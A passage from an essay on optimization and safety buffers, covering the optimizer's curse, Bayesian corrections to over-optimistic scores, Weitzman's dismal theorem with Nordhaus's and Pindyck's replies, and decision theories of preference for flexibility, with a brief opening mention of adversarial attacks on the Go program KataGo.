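The adversary played a huge number of games to find positions that KataGo misjudged. Where a storm hits a power grid, by contrast, doesn't depend on where the planners were most mistaken. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. For ordinary games, then, KataGo's estimate that the danger was negligible was almost right. If only one game in a million would be lost because a ring was captured, guarding against it in every game could easily lose more games than it saved.

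The attacks are therefore weak evidence about buffers against accidents, but good evidence about buffers against thieves, hackers, hostile armies and anyone else who can study a system and choose where to strike. With these opponents, the past frequency of a failure is a poor guide to its future frequency, because an attacker who finds an attack that works will repeat it.

Some of the weaknesses were also easier to exploit than the objection implies. The ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

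A system's owner can also find its weaknesses without an opponent's help. An optimizer that compares thousands of plans looks for those with the highest estimated value. Some of those plans really are good, but others rank highly because the model overrates them.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) calculates how large this effect is. Suppose an analyst scores several plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus a random error that averages zero. The analyst picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan is more likely to come top if its error is high.

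If the plans are equally good and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the winner's average error depends only on the number of plans and the standard deviation of the errors.

| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

A company whose profit forecasts have a standard deviation of $1 million should therefore expect the best-looking of 100 equally good plans to earn about $2.5 million less than its forecast. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula that yields these figures. For n plans, it becomes

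average overestimate = n × ∫ x × F(x)^(n−1) × f(x) dx

where f(x) is the height of the bell curve at an error of x, and F(x) is the probability of an error below x. The winner's error is x if one plan has that error and the other n − 1 all have smaller ones, which is why F(x) appears to the power n − 1.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's average overestimate (its score minus its true value) is never negative, even when the plans aren't equally good. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best plan's, because the analyst chose the highest score. The winner's true value is no higher than the best plan's. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero.

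The curse is weaker when some plans are clearly better than others. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the 0.54 figure as a correction, after finding that their original simulation had given only 0.22. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If an oil company overestimates the size of a field, it will overrate every plan for drilling there, so the mistake won't help one plan beat another.

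Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision. If all the scores are equally reliable, the analyst can usually do no better than pick the highest. But a company that expects $2.5 million too much may keep too small a cash buffer for a disappointing year.

### When wider search leads to thinner buffers

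The curse can also lead to bad decisions if some scores are less reliable than others, which is likely when plans have buffers of different sizes. A factory with three months of spare parts will earn about the same whether or not a supplier fails. The earnings of a factory with three days of parts depend heavily on how often suppliers fail and for how long, and those are often the least certain numbers in the model.

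Suppose plans with a thick buffer are all truly worth 100, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Plans with a thin buffer are all truly worth 95, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The optimizer scores equal numbers of both kinds and picks the plan with the highest score.

| Plans of each kind | Chance of picking a thin buffer | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
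|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 102.0 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 49% | 103.9 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 110.5 | 95.3 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 120.1 | 95.0 |

An optimizer that compares one plan of each kind usually keeps the thick buffer. An optimizer that compares 100 of each almost never keeps it, and its actual results are worse even though its predicted results are much better.

This is a serious problem for the claim that fragility comes from poor models and not from optimization. Every row of the table uses the same model with the same errors, and every score is right on average. The loss grows only because the optimizer searches more widely. The model is still partly responsible, since perfect scores would remove the problem, but so is the search.

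The example exaggerates the danger because it assumes that all plans of a kind are equally good, so a wider search can't find a better one. In practice, a wider search will also find some plans that really are better. The risk is greatest when the errors are large compared with the real differences between plans. The networks that set Amazon's and Alibaba's orders might be at risk, since their training favors whatever scores best in a simulator.

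More search made KataGo less vulnerable. When KataGo searched further ahead, it checked its network's estimates against the exact rules of Go, and it sometimes found in time that the ring was in danger. The optimizer in the table has nothing to check its scores against and only searches for higher ones. The adversary's training resembled the optimizer's search, because it tried many ways of playing against a fixed network and kept those that the network evaluated wrongly. A company that uses extra computing power to test its favorite plan is therefore doing something very different from one that uses it to score another thousand plans.

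### How a Bayesian optimizer corrects its scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what the optimizer believed about the plans' values before it scored them. When the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected value is

corrected value = w × score + (1 − w) × prior average

with

w = v² / (v² + e²)

where v is the standard deviation of the plans' true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. An unreliable score has a large e and therefore a small weight, w. If the prior is right, the corrected value of the winner is right on average, however many plans the optimizer compares.

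In the example, the true values average 97.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The weight is then 0.86 for a plan with a thick buffer and 0.06 for one with a thin buffer. Among ten plans of each kind, the best-looking thin-buffer plan scores 110.4 on average, which the correction reduces to 98.3. The best-looking thick-buffer plan falls only from 101.5 to 101.0. The optimizer now keeps the thick buffer almost every time. This strongly supports the reply, because the optimizer needs no special preference for safety and only has to account for how unreliable its scores are.

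The correction fails if the optimizer wrongly treats the scores for thin buffers as being as reliable as the others. If it assumes a standard deviation of 1 for them too, it reduces 110.4 only to 108.6 and still picks the thin buffer.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested this kind of correction at Meta, which runs many experiments on its products and launches the changes that appear to work. They prove that a Bayesian estimate needs no further adjustment for having picked the winners if the prior matches the distribution of true effects. Across 167 experiments that Meta ran twice, a standard Bayesian correction reduced the average error by 12% compared with taking the results at face value, and a version that adjusts the amount of correction for each experiment reduced it by 21%.

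In simulations, the standard correction did best when the prior was right. The adjustable version held up better when the researchers deliberately made the prior wrong, for instance by giving the true effects fatter tails than the prior had. In a later version of the paper, Mudd and five co-authors (2026) report less bias than existing methods even when the data depart substantially from the model's assumptions.

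But Meta can repeat an experiment and see how far its first estimate was off. Ben-Haim asks where an optimizer is supposed to get its prior when it has no such record. One alternative is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the plan that can withstand the largest error before falling below it:

robustness = (score − minimum) / typical size of the error

With a minimum of 90, the best of ten thick buffers has a robustness of (101.5 − 90)/1, or 11.5, and the best thin buffer has (110.4 − 90)/10, or about 2, so the optimizer chooses the thick buffer. This comparison doesn't require the probability of any particular error, but it does require knowing that the scores for thin buffers are about ten times less reliable. If the minimum is above about 100.6, the optimizer chooses the thin buffer instead, because the thick one can barely reach that minimum.

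Neither method helps much if the optimizer learns about its errors only from quiet years, which, like Alibaba's calm months, don't show whether a thin buffer is enough. After ten such years, the optimizer may treat the scores for thin buffers as very reliable and give them nearly full weight. Testing a pessimistic scenario won't necessarily reveal the mistake. A reader commenting on *The best cause will disappoint you*, an essay about choosing between charities, points out that such scenarios often just lower the numbers already in the model and still leave out costs nobody thought to include.

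## Climate catastrophe, and giving a probability to what the model leaves out

An optimizer can assign some probability to outcomes that are missing from its list of scenarios and worse than any yet observed. A defender of the reply can say that a good optimizer would do this and pay for protection. Climate economists' estimates of how much it should pay range from a tiny share of income to nearly all of it, and much of the difference comes from the choice of objective.

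### How an unknown spread fattens the tail

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, studies a planner who is unsure how much people will be able to consume about two centuries from now. C is future consumption divided by today's, so it is 0.5 if people can consume only half as much. In the main example, the natural logarithm of C follows a bell curve, and the planner knows the curve's center but has to estimate its standard deviation from a limited number of observations.

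Not knowing the standard deviation makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of an outcome more than 6 below the center is about one in a billion if it is 1 and 2.3% if it is 3, so the overall chance is 1.1%. A planner who used the average standard deviation of 2 would put the chance at 0.13%, about eight times too low.

A careful planner averages over every possible standard deviation, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The result is a fat-tailed curve called Student's t-distribution. With ten observations and a prior that favors no particular scale, an outcome at least five estimated standard deviations below the center has a chance of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million on a bell curve. At ten standard deviations, the chance is 1 in 1.3 million, compared with about 1 in 130 billion trillion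 on a bell curve. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's, because very rare disasters hardly ever appear in the data.

This is the correction that the overconfident newsvendor needed, applied to the whole economy.

### Why the expected loss has no limit

Weitzman's planner is risk-averse. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C^η, where η measures the strength of the risk aversion. If η is 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to 1% of today's level. The amount of present consumption that the planner should give up for one more guaranteed unit in the future is

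price of a guaranteed future unit = β × E[1/C^η]

where β is a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of the future.

On a logarithmic scale, a fall to 0.01% of today's consumption is twice as deep as a fall to 1%, and a fall to 0.000001% is twice as deep again. With ten observations, each doubling makes the outcome at most about 1,000 times less likely. But the first doubling makes an extra unit of consumption 10,000 times more valuable, and the second makes it another 100 million times more valuable. The value rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value of an extra unit has no limit. The planner should therefore give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the future, a result Weitzman calls the "dismal theorem".

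Weitzman doesn't recommend following this advice literally. To get a finite answer, he adds a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and sets it using a number λ. For an individual, λ is the value of a statistical life, which researchers estimate at very roughly 100 times a year's consumption. Someone with a λ of 100 would need about 1% more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. λ is presumably much larger for civilization as a whole, but nobody knows how large.

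If η is 2, Weitzman's utility function becomes 1 + λ − 1/C for people who survive and zero for those who don't. Suppose a catastrophe that kills everyone has probability q, and paying a share w of consumption would prevent it. The most the planner should pay is the w that makes the two choices equally good:

1 + λ − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q) × λ, or w = qλ/(1 + qλ).

With a λ of 1,000, a 0.5% chance of catastrophe justifies spending up to 83% of consumption.

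### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the uncapped utility function leads to absurd policies. Suppose an asteroid might hit Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20 or much smaller. Nordhaus argues that real societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive.

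Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail isn't enough to produce the infinity. If the probability density of very low consumption C is proportional to C^k, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. Nordhaus estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of the estimates were between 2.3 and 4.5. With a k of 3, the infinity requires an η of at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people normally show.

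That margin is not very comfortable. For falls of more than 70%, the estimate of k was about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 3.4. Some of the deepest falls also came from a single country, Liberia. The data therefore contain little information about outcomes near zero, where Weitzman expects data to be least useful. Weitzman also puts the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which makes extreme falls far more likely than in Nordhaus's version.

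They also disagree about the climate itself. Weitzman assumed that doubling greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C, while calling these estimates "unbelievably crude". The estimates rest partly on an average of the upper limits in 22 studies. Nordhaus replies that combining partly independent studies should narrow the range, which averaging their upper limits fails to do. He uses 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice to put a ceiling of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling. A ceiling on warming would remove the infinity if the damage from that much warming were also limited.

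Weitzman had already argued that a ceiling on warming would leave the planner just as unsure about the damage. Suppose 2°C of warming reduces consumption by 2%. One common formula, 1/(1 + a × warming²), implies a loss of 67% at 20°C. An exponential formula that also gives 2% at 2°C implies a loss of 87%. No observation of mild warming can show which formula is right. If η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is about six times as valuable after the second loss as after the first.

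In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) directly caps the value of an extra unit of consumption. The example assumes that T degrees of warming cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, a far harsher effect than most climate models assume. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The table uses Pindyck's formulas, with η at 2, to show the average value of an extra unit of consumption if that value stops rising at a given loss of consumption. With no warming, the value would be 1.

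| Loss at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% of consumption (5°C) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% of consumption (10°C) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% of consumption (100°C) | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low cap, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more protection than the fat-tailed one because it gives more probability to moderately severe warming. With the fat tail, raising the cap from a 91% loss to a 99% loss makes an extra unit about five times as valuable. A cap removes the infinity, as Pindyck argues, but the planner then has to choose where to set it.

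Weitzman (2009) anticipated this objection, noting that a cap replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the cap is set. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. That seems the right defense, because the infinity comes from an unrealistic utility function, but the sensitivity to the cap remains after the infinity is removed.

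Nordhaus's other objection, which is more useful for deciding about buffers, is that the dismal theorem doesn't include any policies. If no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they contribute the same loss whatever the planner does, so they should not affect the choice. A planner who faces an enormous expected loss still has to ask how much of it a particular buffer would remove. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis is valid.

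Later work suggests that unlikely outcomes matter a great deal without overriding everything else. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) attributes around half or more of the expected loss of welfare to outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely", meaning those with a chance of 5% or less. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a full climate-economy model. Its estimates depended strongly on the tails, but under some plausible assumptions they also depended on the weight given to future generations. Stand-Up Economist's *Climate change fat tails my paper with Gerard Roe* describes research on the ocean's huge capacity to absorb heat and on the long delay before the most extreme warming could arrive. A richer society might cope better with a disaster that takes centuries to develop, but it might also notice the danger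 too late to reverse it.

### What a risk-neutral optimizer would pay

If η is zero, an extra unit of consumption is equally valuable in good times and bad. The price of a guaranteed future unit is then β, however unsure the planner is about the spread, so the fat tail that produced the infinity has no effect on it.

A risk-neutral optimizer will also give up no more for protection than the loss it expects without it. If a disaster has probability q and everything the optimizer could lose is worth W, that expected loss is at most q × W. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything therefore justifies giving up at most a thousandth of W, and less if the protection is only partly effective.

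The table compares this ceiling with the most that Weitzman's risk-averse planner should pay, as a share of consumption.

| Chance of total loss | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse, λ = 100 | Risk-averse, λ = 1,000 | Risk-averse, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The optimizers in the middle row have the same belief about the danger and acknowledge their ignorance equally, but the most cautious should pay up to about 900 times as much as the risk-neutral one. This is a serious difficulty for the reply, because reserving some probability for surprises could lead to a huge buffer or almost none, depending on how cautious the optimizer is.

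A risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average consumption, might even welcome the uncertainty. In Weitzman's basic model, the fat tail also extends upward, to impossibly high levels of consumption. Average future consumption is therefore infinite, and the planner would pay to keep the gamble.

The ceiling also depends on whose losses the objective counts. A company that escapes most of the harm from a disaster, as the owners of the Texas power plants did, has a much lower ceiling than a regulator who counts everyone's losses. Counting future generations could raise the ceiling much further.

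### Choosing menus without listing what might happen

Weitzman's planner doesn't know how bad climate change could be, but does know that temperature and consumption matter. Some events don't appear in the model at all. Robust optimization protects against the worst case within a chosen set of scenarios, but it doesn't reliably protect against events outside that set.

Decision theorists have tried to avoid needing a list of events by studying how people choose between sets of options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who picks a set of options now and will pick one item from it later. Suppose a diner chooses a menu today for a dinner several months away. A diner who knows what they will want can judge each menu by its best dish. If the diner prefers a menu of steak and fish to a menu of either one alone, they must be unsure which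 they will want.

Kreps assumes that adding a dish never makes a menu worse. Kreps also assumes that if adding a dish to a menu makes no difference, adding it to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either. Anyone whose choices satisfy these conditions behaves as if they had a list of possible future moods and valued a menu by the formula

value of a menu = sum over all moods of the value of its best dish in that mood.

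Arrow and Fisher also compared the best use in each situation, but they started with a list of what the wild land might be worth, whereas Kreps derives a list from the diner's choices. The diner may know that a longer menu is worth paying for without being able to say what could happen.

Kreps's method doesn't identify a single list of moods. If the diner prefers longer menus to shorter ones, the moods on either side of this table would explain that preference.

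| Dish | Mood 1 | Mood 2 | Mood 3 | Mood A | Mood B | Mood C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Pasta | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 with the numbered moods, and 3, 5 and 6 with the lettered moods. Both lists rank the menus the same way. But the third dish adds as much value as the second with the numbered moods and only half as much with the lettered moods, so the diner's choices don't show how quickly the value of extra flexibility declines.

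Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solve this problem by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu offers steak, or a coin toss between fish and pasta. Adding a coin toss between steak and pasta is worthless with the numbered moods. With the lettered moods, it improves the best choice in mood C from 1 to 1.5. The diner's reaction to the extra coin toss therefore helps to show which list is right. If people evaluate lotteries by their average utility, enough choices of this kind identify an essentially unique list, and a longer list indicates more uncertainty about the future. (In a later correction, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues strengthened the assumptions behind two of the results.)

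Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the person in their model has foreseen every possible future preference or only behaves like someone who has.

These theories can't determine how large a buffer should be. They take a person's choices between menus as given and find beliefs that would explain them. Someone who chooses to keep $1 million in reserve reveals that they value flexibility at least that much, but the theories can't show that $1 million is enough. The 2013 article *Preference for flexibility and random choice* identifies when a person completely overlooks moods that later occur. A diner who has overlooked a mood can have a consistent taste for flexibility and still buy too little flexibility.

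The choices are also hard to check against evidence. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that the earlier models can't separate how likely a mood is from how much the person would care. A 1% chance of needing something desperately and a 10% chance of needing it a tenth as much would produce the same choices. Sadowski's solution is to observe how people choose menus after receiving different information. The newsvendor rule instead uses probabilities and costs that someone can estimate separately.

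*Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* adds that the earlier models can't handle decisions about how much to save, and develops one that can. But that model's uncertainty is about a person's future taste for spending, so the model doesn't help with an emergency nobody has imagined.

### Expecting to discover something new

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism" is a rule for how people revise their beliefs when they discover possibilities they had never considered. Suppose a farmer gives a 70% chance to a normal year, 20% to a drought and 10% to a flood, and then learns of a new crop disease. If the farmer gives the disease a 10% chance, the other chances fall to 63%, 18% and 9%, so the drought is still twice as likely as the flood. The rule preserves the ratios between the old probabilities, but it doesn't determine how likely the disease is.

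That rule applies after the discovery. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, go further and consider someone who expects to make discoveries. The person has a belief about how likely they are to encounter an unknown consequence, and assigns it a utility without being able to describe it. Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, is the published version. In simplified form, the value of a plan is

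(1 − p) × average utility of the known consequences + p × u

where p is the chance that the plan leads to something unknown, and u is the utility of the unknown.

This is close to what the defender of the reply had in mind. Suppose a company's plan without a buffer has an average utility of 100 from the known consequences and a probability p of 2% of leading to an unknown one, whose utility is u. A buffer reduces the average to 98 and p to 1%. The plans are equally good when u is −98, so the company should buy the buffer if it thinks the unknown consequence is worse than that. It should not if it expects surprises to be mildly bad, or even good. Nobody can estimate u with much confidence from past surprises, because the next one may be nothing like them. If u can be infinitely negative, any positive p justifies spending everything, and the planner needs some other limit on spending.

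Other versions still require this judgment. Walker and Dietz (2011) describe people who know they are unaware of some relevant factors and may dislike that kind of uncertainty more than other kinds. This "ignorance aversion" would favor plans that are less exposed to the unknown, but how strongly depends on the person. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the theory to long periods in which people's awareness can keep growing. These theories strengthen the reply by making it coherent to give up resources for protection against something one can't describe, but p and u still determine how much to give up.

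### General and specific buffers

The theories also don't determine which buffer to hold. Under Kreps's first condition, one menu is at least as good as another if it contains everything on the other. This condition can't rank money against a warehouse of masks, because neither provides everything the other does. Money can pay for many things that masks can't replace, but it can't produce a mask on the first morning of an epidemic.

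An organization needs reserves with many uses because it can't stockpile the right thing for an emergency it has never imagined. It also needs them if the list of possible emergencies is long. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of its income to avoid if it were the only one. Insuring against all of them separately would cost 120% of income.

A general reserve can be much cheaper because one sum of money protects against many dangers. Suppose a city faces 20 possible emergencies, each with a 1% chance in a given year, and needs $1 million of supplies for any one of them. A separate stockpile for each would cost $20 million. If the emergencies are independent, a cash reserve of $2 million is enough in all but about one year in 1,000. The cash could also pay for the response to an emergency that wasn't on the list.

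This works only if someone else can sell the city what it needs. If every city needs the same supplies at once and prices rise tenfold, the $2 million will buy only a fifth of what one emergency requires. Cash is a claim on other people's goods, so it protects one city or company much better than it protects the whole world. Weitzman similarly distinguishes a risk to one part of a society's assets, which is naturally limited, from climate change, which could damage all of them together.

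Adaptable capacity depends less on sellers. A factory that can switch products can make the missing goods itself, if it still has power, workers and materials. Toyota's chip stockpile could only make up for missing chips, but it could do so whatever had caused the shortage. Extra gas turbines in Texas could replace any other power plant on an ordinary day, but not during the freeze. How general a buffer is therefore depends on how many kinds of disruption it can withstand as well as how many needs it can meet.

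An optimizer can compare the alternatives if it is willing to guess some numbers. Suppose a dollar spent on masks prevents $10 of harm in an epidemic and is useless in any other emergency. A dollar of cash prevents $2 of harm in an epidemic and $6 in other emergencies. If p is the chance of an epidemic and r is the chance of any other emergency, the masks are the better use of a dollar when

10p > 2p + 6r, or p > 0.75r.

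The chance r has to include emergencies that nobody has listed, so it is partly a guess, but the guess may not need to be accurate. If an epidemic is five times as likely as everything else combined, masks are clearly the better choice. A hospital would still usually want some of both, since the first box of masks is worth more than the thousandth.

General reserves are also easier to misuse. A manager can spend a cash reserve on an office refurbishment, but can't easily put a million masks to another use. Dekel and colleagues allow for this by dropping Kreps's assumption that more options are never worse, since a person may want to avoid temptation or may find a long menu hard to analyze. An organization that expects its managers to misuse a cash reserve may sensibly prefer a stockpile, even though it protects against fewer dangers.

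Time is another general buffer, because it lets people find out what has gone wrong and decide what to do. Weitzman notes that climate change develops more slowly than some other disasters, which gives society more chance to learn and change course. But the climate may take centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases, so by the time people see the worst effects coming, much of the warming may be unavoidable. Weitzman therefore recommends research into methods of cooling the planet artificially, for emergency use if warming becomes extreme. Artificial cooling is a specific buffer against a disaster of unknown size, and Weitzman warns that it could have serious side effects.

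Past losses are probably a better guide to the size of a general reserve than any of these theories, because a planner can use their frequency without predicting what will cause the next one. In Nordhaus's data, 11% of observations belonged to ten-year periods in which a country's output per person fell by at least 15%, and about 1% involved a fall of more than half. Wars and turmoil in commodity prices caused many of the worst cases. These frequencies give no direct estimate for a loss larger than any on record, or for one that hits every country at once.
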